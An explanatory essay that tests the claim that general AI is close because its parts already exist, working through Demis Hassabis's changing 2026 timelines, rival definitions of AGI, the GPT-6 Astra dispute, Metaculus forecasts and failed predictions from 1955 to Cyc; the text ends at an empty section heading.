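# How to judge the claim that general AI is close because its parts already exist

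## What the claim says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) usually means an AI system that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about what would qualify, when such a system will exist, and whether one already does. Those who think it is close often argue that machines already use language, recognise images, write software and work through hard problems, so most of the parts exist and only a step or so remains.

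Demis Hassabis made a fairly careful version of this argument in 2026 and revised it several times that year. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, when Koray Kavukcuoglu succeeded him (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves*, 2026). Hassabis is now chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

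In January, at Davos, Demis Hassabis said that general AI might take "one or two more big breakthroughs". Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, lists Hassabis's candidates: continual learning (acquiring lasting knowledge and skill after training), better memory, more efficient use of context, and long-term reasoning and planning. Hassabis said it remained to be seen whether scaling up existing ideas would supply these, but if pushed, he would side with those who expect to need new ideas. He put general AI five to ten years away.

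By late April the list had barely changed. In an interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, machine-transcribed in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026), he said that one or two things might still be missing, and named continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and consistency. But he now put the chance that general AI needs another big idea at about 50-50, and expected general AI around 2030. Three weeks later, in a talk at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduced, he said 2030, plus or minus a year. In October, in a magazine profile that Mint carried, he said two to three years and added that he was "updating nearer and nearer."

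His earlier estimates do not fit neatly with a steady approach to general AI. In 2023 he said human-level AI was possibly a few years away (Bove, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*), and in 2025 he put it at about 2030 (Axios, *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030*). His estimate had moved later by January 2026, and then it moved earlier again.

| When he spoke | What he said | In calendar years |
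|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | possibly "just a few years" | no clear range |
| May 2025 | around 2030 | about 2030 |
| January 2026 | five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| April 2026 | around 2030 | about 2030 |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | two to three years | late 2028 to late 2029 |

(The October profile gives his earlier 2026 figure as three to five years. That fits what he said in May, and it doesn't fit January. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that outlets quote different earlier figures and calls the trajectory disputed.)

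Over nine months, Hassabis moved the latest date in his range about seven years earlier. In May he told Axios, for *DeepMind CEO* (2026), that his date reflected growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path, and he pointed to the progress of agents. At Stanford he said that several technologies he had thought were further out were now coming together. The Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), attributes the October revision partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company. These are all reasons to move a date, some better than others, but none is that someone has solved continual learning. In May he still spoke of extra things that the leading labs could see they needed.

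He has consistently held that large foundation models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, will be a key component of general AI. He told Kantrowitz he was sure of this and disagreed with the researcher Yann LeCun, whom he described as seeing these models as a dead end. He leaves open whether they are the only component. His certainty gives little support for the date, because someone can be sure that a component belongs in the finished machine and have no idea how long the rest will take.

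### The vocabulary of the claim

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text one token at a time, where a token is often a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on billions of internal numbers called weights. During training, software adjusts the weights to improve the output, using enormous quantities of text and later human feedback and practice problems. The broader term "foundation model" includes models that also handle images, sound or video. After training, the weights normally stay the same, however many conversations the model has.

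When a model answers, it can draw only on its weights and its context window, which holds a limited amount of instructions, conversation and documents at once. Hassabis compares the window to working memory, in which people hold around seven digits and current models hold a million tokens or more. Material outside the window has no effect on the answer unless other software puts it back.

An agent is a model that acts towards a goal over many steps. The model proposes an action, such as running code. Other software carries it out and adds the result to the context window, and the cycle repeats. The harness is the software around the model, including its tools, stored notes and instructions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score systems. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model, so a benchmark result reflects both the model and the harness. The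 harness also matters for the claim that the parts exist, because a system may have "memory" only in the sense that its harness keeps a file of notes.

### Five things to check

Any claim of this form has five elements: a target, a list of existing parts, the connections between those parts, a remaining step, and a date. A speaker can be badly wrong about one of these even if they are right about the other four.

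By general AI, Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive capabilities people have, including the creativity of the best scientists and artists, so that it could produce a new theory of physics or a new genre of art. It would also need physical intelligence, the control that an athlete has over a body. In January he thought existing systems were nowhere near this kind of creativity and still a long way off in robotics. Yet neither invention nor bodily skill is on his list of one or two missing things. For the claim to hold, either these abilities must follow once learning, memory and planning are in place, or the list must be incomplete. Accounts of his proposed test also differ. In Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), the system must reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905 from what people knew by 1901, while Free Press Journal describes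 a system with knowledge up to 1911 that must derive general relativity.

The parts that Hassabis says already exist are the main methods of current AI: training on very large bodies of data, further training on human feedback, and "chain of thought", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. He is confident that the final design will include all of them. The test of each part is how reliably it works and over how wide a range of conditions. Hassabis himself observes that models solve gold-medal problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but still make elementary arithmetic errors when a question is phrased a certain way.

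Public versions of the claim give the least attention to the connections, and he offers an example of why they deserve more. He likes to play chess against Gemini, Google's model, and read its written reasoning. Sometimes the model identifies a move as a blunder, finds nothing better, and plays it anyway. It has some ability to judge moves and to choose them, but the judgement doesn't control the choice. He thinks one or two tweaks might fix gaps of this kind. He also agreed with his interviewer that putting everything into the context window, the current substitute for continual learning, amounts to duct tape.

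A date such as "two to three years" means little without the day the speaker said it and the target he had in mind. Rival views can be divided into the same five elements. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, its model of September 2026, marks the start of the "AGI era". Anyone who takes that to mean general AI has arrived is saying that no step remains, and needs to explain what the target was. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, thinks general AI is decades away, according to Fast Company Middle East. Anyone who holds that view needs to explain what is still missing and why it should take decades.

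### Three readings of the remaining step

"One or two things missing" could describe three quite different situations. Memory is a useful example. In April, Hassabis raised the demand for a system that understands what has happened in your life over a month or two.

On the scaling reading, the method is fine and there is too little of it. Hassabis estimated that a million tokens hold only about 20 minutes of live video. An hour then takes 3 million tokens, and a month of 16-hour days about 1.4 billion. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released that month, so the month of video needs a window some 1,400 times larger. If windows grew tenfold a year, that would take a little over three years. If they doubled every year it would take more than ten. Cost matters too: at Fable's list price of $8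 per million input tokens, a single pass over the month would cost about $11,500, or about $290 if all of it came at the discounted rate for stored input. (Fable accepts text and images and not video, so this is only a yardstick.)

The evidence for the scaling reading is therefore the trend in window size, in price, and in accuracy as the window fills up. The delay depends on chips, electricity and money, which people can forecast fairly well. 澎湃新闻 reports that Hassabis said in an April interview that computing power was the biggest bottleneck. That fits this reading, though researchers also need computing power to try out new ideas.

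The engineering reading starts from his objection to storing everything. Even with a perfect record, the system must find the one item relevant to the decision at hand. Known methods for summarising, discarding and retrieving information partly solve this problem. DeepMind's Atari-playing program of 2013 also learned by replaying its successful attempts many times, an idea borrowed from research on the brain. If this reading is right, each ingredient has worked somewhere, and the remaining job is to make them work together reliably in messier surroundings. Evidence of progress would be a working demonstration on a smaller problem, followed by failure rates that fall as people put in effort. Testing and repair cause the delay, which can be long because rare failures remain after the common ones have been fixed.

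On the breakthrough reading, notes and retrieval aren't enough, because the model itself has to change with experience. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that ideally it would, and that nobody has worked out how to do this. DeepMind's game-playing systems did build on what they had already learned, but he calls it an open question whether such methods would work in the real world. The evidence for this reading is mostly that known methods keep failing in the same way and that nobody can demonstrate the ability even on a small scale. There is no trend from which to estimate how long the breakthrough would take.

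DeepMind's early history illustrates that last problem. Its first target was the video game Pong, which its system had to play using only the pixels on the screen. The system didn't win a point for what felt to Hassabis like six months, though it may have been two, and he wondered whether the company was ten or twenty years too early. Then the system won a point, then several, then whole games. Before the first point, there was no trend from which anyone could have predicted it. Hassabis describes the improvement that followed as the usual pattern in AI: once something works at all, people can generally optimise it. The work that remains after a breakthrough is therefore engineering.

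He tells a similar story about AlphaFold, saying that most people thought the protein problem was at least ten or twenty years from being solved. DeepMind started on it in 2016 and, according to Mint's profile, had effectively solved it in 2020. So delays of this kind can be much shorter than experts expect. But these stories come from a laboratory that made the discovery, and we are less likely to hear from teams that tried and failed.

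The readings are also hard to reconcile with a narrow date. In late April Hassabis gave even odds that general AI needs at least one more big idea, and in May he gave 2030 as the date, with a margin of a year either side. If general AI does need another idea, that date can be right only if someone finds the idea in roughly the time the engineering takes. That is a separate claim about how fast discoveries arrive. He may have grounds for it in unpublished results, which outsiders can't check. In July, in his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called general AI "probably only a few short years away" and wrote that nobody knows for sure what will happen from here.

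### The strongest systems in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the leading models are Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 family. They write and run software, use tools, carry out multi-step tasks as agents, and solve some problems that experts find extremely hard. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that at the start of the year people were not yet routinely using models to build entire applications, and that start-ups now do in a weekend what would once have felt like years of work (ETV Bharat, *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'*, 2026). His speech was also a sales pitch. Kavukcuoglu credits Google's faster progress to models that help develop their successors, under human oversight. The models still have odd weaknesses. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2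 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted.

### The order of the steps

The first step is to define general AI, because a lower bar can turn "three years away" into "already here" without any change in the machines. The second is to check the record of earlier claims of the same form, which gives a starting probability before the details of the present case can sway the judgment. The third is to rate the parts and the connections between them, and to ask whether the gaps call for engineering or for a discovery. Driverless cars then serve as a past case for testing the method. The next steps are to compare current systems with people and to measure the trends over time. Expert forecasts come late so that they don't influence the ratings. The last step is to combine all of this into a probability and see how much of the original claim it supports.

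## Deciding what would count as general AI

If people can define general AI after seeing what a machine does, no claim about it can turn out false, because optimists can loosen the definition until an existing model meets it and sceptics can tighten it each time one does. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes court filings in the dispute between Elon Musk and OpenAI which claim that GPT-4, a model from 2023, had already achieved a form of general AI. Andrew Ng says general AI is decades away. Part of this disagreement may be about the technology, but nobody can tell how much until both sides define general AI.

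### Four kinds of definition

OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, defines general AI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into breadth (many kinds of work) and autonomy (no person directing every action). Employers already track hours, pay and mistakes, so people could test this definition if they agreed on whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages. Fletcher and Khan describe a more exact version from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the work and the employer hires it without learning that it is an AI. Mann's threshold for general AI is passing the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

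An economic target can also change over time. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made the point that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If AI made translation nearly free, translation would shrink as a share of paid work, and the target would shift towards whatever machines still did badly. Using a fixed list of jobs and wages from a particular year avoids this problem. OpenAI's other definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", from *Our vision for the future of AGI*, can't be fixed this way, because it doesn't specify which humans AI must be smarter than, or at what.

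Hassabis's definition requires a system to have the full range of human cognitive abilities, regardless of their economic value. His own laboratory, Google DeepMind, has published a less demanding definition. Fletcher and Khan quote its 2025 wording as "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", whereas Hassabis requires all of them. Definitions also differ in which humans they use for comparison. Hassabis wants the creativity of the best scientists, while Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Very few well-educated adults could produce a new theory of physics, so a machine could match them and still be far from meeting Hassabis's definition.

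His proposed Einstein test measures invention. In Free Press Journal's version, a system that has only the knowledge of 1911 must derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The test is appealing because physicists already know the right answer, and a system that has seen no later texts can't have copied it. But the training data must exclude all later physics, including modern notes in editions of old books, and one leaked textbook could spoil the result. A failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text exists from before 1911 than current models train on, and nearly every human would also fail. A pass would be strong evidence of one rare ability but fairly weak evidence of generality.

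François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, objects to judging intelligence by skill at all. In 2019 he proposed that intelligence is "skill-acquisition efficiency", in Fletcher and Khan's summary. He argues that developers can produce skill at any known task with enough data or tuning, so a high score on known tasks is weak evidence of how a system would cope with a task it has never met. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and finish a video game with the same score, one after 10 hours of play and the other after 10,000. On Chollet's account, the 10-hour learner is far more intelligent. This definition is hard to apply because testers must know what a system had already seen in training, which outsiders often can't check.

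In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid of levels. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes its two dimensions. Performance is how a system "compares to human-level performance for a given task", and generality is "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds for general systems across most tasks: "Competent" is the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" above everyone. Systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging", the level below Competent. The table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) shows that the grid's column for general systems covers non-physical tasks, including learning new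 skills.

The levels distinguish degrees of performance but barely distinguish degrees of breadth. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scale classes every system as either narrow or general, and they proposed five degrees of generality instead. Google DeepMind's later paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), treats the levels as a first step and proposes a list of the aspects of human cognition that a general system should match.

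An invented example shows how far the definitions can diverge. Of 100 tasks, 80 are mental and 20 are physical. A system matches the median skilled adult on 76 of the mental tasks and 2 of the physical ones, and it reaches the 90th percentile on 45 of the mental ones.

- On the 2023 scale it is Competent general AI. It is even Expert if "most" means more than half (45 of 80 is 56%), though not if "most" means nine in ten.
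- It misses Hassabis's bar by at least four mental tasks before anyone looks at the physical ones.
- Whether it meets OpenAI's depends on how many of those tasks it does better than people, what the tasks pay, and whether the 22 it fails turn up in nearly every job.
- On Chollet's definition the scores settle nothing, because they don't include how much practice the system needed.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

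OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 under the slogan "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, used the phrase at a press briefing. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that he believed the model qualified as general AI. He also said, more cautiously, that people looking back might date general AI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. OpenAI made no formal claim of general AI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard. On 7 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

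OpenAI's leaders disagreed about whether general AI had arrived. Days before the launch, Sam Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and an "irrelevant marketing term". Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, compares three statements made within about ten days. Altman said that OpenAI wasn't quite there but would have an internal system he'd call general AI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way there. Brockman welcomed everyone to the AGI era. Chen's figure needs a defined end point even more than a yes-or-no answer does, because without one the remaining 20% could be almost any amount of work.

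The critics Information Age interviewed didn't dispute Astra's results. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said, "I'd be amazed if it really has matched all human cognitive capabilities". He expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. Brockman had stressed how fast Astra gets through spreadsheets, forms and web pages. Both men could be right, because a system might outperform people at most paid office work and still fail at something a child finds easy. Such a system would meet a loose reading of OpenAI's definition but not Hassabis's.

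Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field's claims, set a different condition in 2022. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* quotes his definition, which requires flexibility and generality together with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". The weaker results matter most by that standard. OpenAI's figures, as reported by Business Standard, include 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. Those scores look low for a system meant to be as reliable as a person, but we would need human scores on the same tasks to be sure. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of unfamiliar games, said it was not claiming that Astra was general AI, even though the model did very well on the benchmark.

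Two of the arguments against calling Astra general AI are weaker than they seem. Johnson doesn't believe that Astra is general AI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That is a good reason to withhold judgment, but it is an equally good reason not to say confidently that Astra isn't general AI. The Huxiu article argues that general AI can't have arrived yet, because its arrival would end the dispute over whether it has. But the dispute could continue indefinitely whatever the machine does, because the term is vague.

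The definition of general AI also once had financial consequences. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft provided that Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared general AI, but the contract didn't define the term. In 2023 the companies added a second trigger, profits of about $100 billion, and in October 2025 they added a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration. Under such terms, OpenAI stands to gain if general AI is declared early, while Microsoft benefits from a delay. In April 2026 the companies replaced the triggers with fixed end dates of 2032 for Microsoft's licence and 2030 for its revenue share, so a declaration no longer had to be verified by a panel. When a reporter later asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring general AI, he replied that the term no longer had a link to the Microsoft agreement and was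 now more of a spiritual concept.

### How far the bar moves the date

Two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus show by how many years a forecast can change with the criteria for general AI. The easier one is Anthony's (2020) *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. It was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, so criteria once used for general AI are now used for a weak form of it. The full criteria for the harder question appear in a copy on Manifold, another forecasting site, titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

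| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | at least 75% on every task, and 90% on average, in a question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
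| Problem solving | 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, with fewer than ten such exams in the training data | at least 90% on interview-level programming problems, counting only the first answer |
| Learning or dexterity | explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions |
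| People who can do it | a typical college-educated person, easily | at least some people |

In a Turing test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A Winograd schema is a sentence in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. Both questions rule out a bundle of specialist programs by requiring one unified system that can, for example, explain its reasoning on a task. Either a demonstration or a credible statement by the developers is enough to settle each question. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

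On 26 October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was September 2027 for the easier question, based on about 1,800 forecasters, and November 2030 for the harder one, based on about 1,900.

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general | First general | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

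So the difference in wording alone shifted the median by more than three years in October, and by more than five a year before. The model car probably explains much of the gap, since nothing on the easier list requires a robot, though the longer and more hostile Turing test must matter too. The medians also move a lot in both directions with the news. In February 2025 the median for the harder question was April 2030, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and by October it had moved more than three years later. The Decoder, a news site, once reported a median of January 2026 for the easier question, and that date has passed with the question still open.

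Taken literally, the October forecasts for the easier question mean that forecasters saw about a one in four chance that somebody had already announced a qualifying system by 23 September 2026, a month before the forecast. That can make sense, because the question counts from the announcement even if the judges confirm it later. Some of the forecasts may also be out of date. Part of the uncertainty is therefore about what the judges will accept.

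The organisers of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test contest, stopped holding it in 2020, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "Ambiguous" in 2025. The weakly general question can still resolve, because its Loebner criterion requires only a test of that type, but somebody has to decide what the contest would have accepted. Commercial models face another obstacle, because a judge can identify one by asking for something its developer has trained it to refuse.

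Neither question measures Hassabis's target. A system could build the Ferrari and pass every other test on the list without ever inventing anything.

### Writing a claim that someone can check

Anthropic forecast "powerful AI" without saying exactly what it would do. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* sets a useful precedent by interpreting this as a testable claim that the system could advance AI research without human help at least about as fast as human researchers would. It also invites correction if that reading is wrong. Some forecasters now drop the term general AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi distinguishes a system that can fully automate AI research from one that can do all digital tasks, and puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

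To make a claim about general AI checkable, its author needs to settle seven things.

1. Tasks. Write the list, or a rule for drawing it, before testing starts, and say whether the system must pass all of them or a stated share.
2. Comparison group. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that "match humans at most tasks" leaves open which humans set the standard. The median adult, the median professional and the best person alive are very different bars.
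3. Reliability. Huxiu gives figures in which a frontier model works alone for 12 hours if half its attempts must succeed, and for only 70 minutes if 80% must. The model is the same, and the required success rate changes the answer tenfold.
4. Cost. A system that needs $10,000 of computing to do a $50 job has the ability, but few employers would use it.
5. Physical work, in or out. If it is in, say what body the system may use.
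6. Date, counted from the day of the claim, with a probability attached.
7. Judge. Name someone in advance who gains nothing from either answer. The companies that write most of the definitions also sell the systems.

The table below fills the gaps in Hassabis's claim of January 2026. The middle column gives his meaning, and the right-hand column gives one of several reasonable choices.

| | What Hassabis supplied | Words added |
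|---|---|---|
| Tasks | all human cognitive capabilities, including invention | 200 mental tasks drawn by outsiders, all of which it must pass, plus the Einstein test |
| Comparison group | people in general, and the best scientists and artists for creativity | the median skilled adult, except in the Einstein test |
| Reliability | no figure | nine successes in ten attempts at each task |
| Cost | no figure | no more than a skilled person's pay for the task |
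| Physical work | in, with an athlete's control of the body | 20 physical tasks, using any robot, at the level of a median adult |
| Date | five to ten years | January 2031 to January 2036, with a probability of 70% |
| Judge | nobody | three experts acceptable to both a supporter and a critic, with no stake in any AI company |

Someone can mark this version true or false. A system that passed too early or too late would make it false, and 2029 would fall outside the range. Hassabis supplied most of the target and the range of years. The reliability, cost, probability and judge had to come from elsewhere, and he might reject any of them. The table also sets a much lower standard for dexterity than he did, that of a median adult rather than an athlete.

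His "one or two more big breakthroughs" also needs a counting rule. One option is to count every method that nobody had before January 2026 and without which the finished system would fall below the bar. This part of the claim can be wrong on its own, because a system might pass in 2033 after no such discoveries or after five.

Invention and physical work are the two requirements that raise this bar the most. Dropping them and relaxing "all" to "most" would bring the target close to the Competent level of the 2023 scale. A system could reach that level years before it met Hassabis's full definition, so his January range does not apply to that lower level.

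## Comparing the claim with earlier ones

For as long as AI has been a field, people have claimed that machine intelligence was close, usually just after a program did something no machine had done before. To compare these claims with those of 2026, we need to know what worked at the time of each one, what the speaker thought remained to be done, what date he gave, and what was actually missing. We should also check the wording, because later writers have exaggerated some of the famous quotations and a journalist may have made one of them up.

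### Claims from 1955 to 1970

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for support to bring ten people together for two months in summer 1956. They started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wrote that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory for some of the brain's higher functions, but that the main obstacle was that nobody could yet write programs that made full use of those computers. They expected a "significant advance" on at least one of four problems: language, abstract concepts, problems only people could solve, and machines that improve themselves.

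The Dartmouth proposal promised an advance rather than a finished machine, a more modest claim than its reputation suggests, but even that was too much for one summer. John McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that the Rockefeller Foundation gave half of the $15,000 the organizers requested, that almost everyone came for short periods, and that there was no real joint work. Only two groups had results from working programs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had a program that proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel had one that learned to play checkers.

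Simon made the boldest early predictions in a banquet speech on 14 November 1957, which he and Newell published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. He said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics took seriously, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. He also said that machines that think, learn and create already existed. In 1958, after writing a chess program, Newell, Shaw and Simon added that "only moderate extrapolation is required from the capacities of programs already in existence" to get the problem-solving power they needed. This is very close to the 2026 claim that the parts exist and that what remains is more of the same kind of work.

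Eight years later, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus checked on these predictions in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He reported that the chess program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves in October 1960. As far as he could tell, chess programs had gone from a reduced board to a full one in nine years of work, and they still played badly. As for the theorem, the scientist W. R. Ashby had praised a geometry program for a new proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, which he thought mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that historians credit the proof to Pappus, in about AD 300.

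IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, according to AGIRecord, a website that logs failed predictions. That was 30 years after Simon's deadline. Simon's prediction about psychology failed, and his prediction about music is hard to judge because he didn't say which critics had to approve.

The perceptron came from a different line of work. Rosenblatt (1958), a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, wrote that the world was about to see a machine that could perceive, recognise and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". In his design, light sensors connect at random to a layer of units, each of which counts toward one of two answers. During training, the experimenter forces the right answer for each picture, and the active units for that answer grow stronger. A new square tends to activate many of the same units as earlier squares, so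 the machine usually answers "square". Rosenblatt calculated that a network with 100 units for each answer, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would have a 92% chance of being right on a figure from the training set and an 85% chance on a new one. He reported that computer simulations had confirmed the theory's main predictions.

Later in the same article, he acknowledged that the existing version could not form categories by itself. Without an experimenter, it drifted towards giving the same answer to everything. Its successful result therefore depended on the human training he had said the machine would not need. The press went further. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes a *New York Times* report that the Navy, which funded the work, expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence".

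Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes the hardware version of Rosenblatt's perceptron as a room-size grid of 400 light sensors. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple networks of this type could solve only a limited class of problems, and funding for them soon dried up. But the perceptron is an ancestor of the neural networks behind today's AI. Mitchell attributes their success from around 2010 to huge datasets, fast parallel chips and better training methods. Rosenblatt had found an important component about 50 years before that success. Hassabis may likewise be right that foundation models belong in the final design, but his date could still be very wrong.

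In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, says the context makes it unclear that Simon meant human-level AI. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. But people would keep a comparative advantage even if machines were better at every job, so this softens the claim less than it might seem to. His prediction about what machines could do was still very strong, and by 1980 it had failed.

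Minsky, who helped write the Dartmouth proposal, made his best-documented prediction in 1967. He said machines could already play games, learn to play games, handle abstract mathematical problems, and deal with expressions in ordinary language. He was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that meant the 1990s.

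A more extreme quotation, which Minsky disputed, comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine by the journalist Brad Darrach. The article quotes him as saying that in three to eight years there will be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. According to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the words "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. The article also misspells the name of the robot it is about and calls Alan Turing "Ronald".

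Minsky later said that he had agreed with McCarthy's joke that an intelligent machine would take "from four to four hundred years". The earliest record Muehlhauser found of him saying so is from 1981, so he may have remembered his earlier view too favorably. Either way, the 1970 quotation is too doubtful to count as a failed prediction, and anyone who cites it as one should mention that Minsky denied it.

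### The Fifth Generation and Cyc

By the early 1980s, companies were making money from expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists. One of them, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The idea was roughly that expert systems were the right approach, and that machines designed for logical reasoning could do much more with it.

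Mitchell explains that expert systems could not adapt to new situations because specialists rely on a great deal of common sense without noticing it, so they never put it into the rules. She reports similar failures in the Fifth Generation project and in the Strategic Computing Initiative, the United States' response to it.

Douglas Lenat tried to fill that gap with Cyc, a project he started in 1984 and expected to take about a decade. People wrote down common-sense knowledge by hand in a logical language that a computer could reason with. Minsky had once thought that about 100,000 facts would be enough, as Dreyfus (1998) recalled in a lecture, but he later considered AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. Cyc's staff went on to enter millions of statements. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that, despite many attempts, including Lenat's, no one yet knew how to give machines common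 sense. In her account, common sense includes both a vast amount of knowledge and the ability to use it to recognise a situation and predict what will happen next. Entering more facts does little to improve that ability.

| Claim | What worked | What seemed to remain | Date | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955 | programmable computers, early theories of neural networks | better programs | an advance in one summer | far more time, and methods nobody had yet |
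| Simon, 1957 | a program that proved theorems in logic | moderate extrapolation | 1967 | a way to handle the huge number of possible moves |
| Rosenblatt, 1958 | telling simple shapes apart | learning without a teacher | "about to", no year | training methods, data and computing power |
| Simon, 1960 | programs for logic and simple puzzles | extension to all work | 1980 | ability to cope outside simplified problems |
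| Minsky, 1967 | games, mathematics, some language | extension to the rest of the intellect | about the 1990s | common sense |
| Minsky, 1970 (he denied it) | a slow mobile robot | not clear | 1973–1978 | not a reliable case |
| Fifth Generation, 1981 | expert systems | machines built for reasoning | about 1991 | common sense and generality |
| Cyc, 1984 | expert systems | common-sense facts, written by hand | about 1994 | a way to apply the facts to new situations |

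### The first-step fallacy

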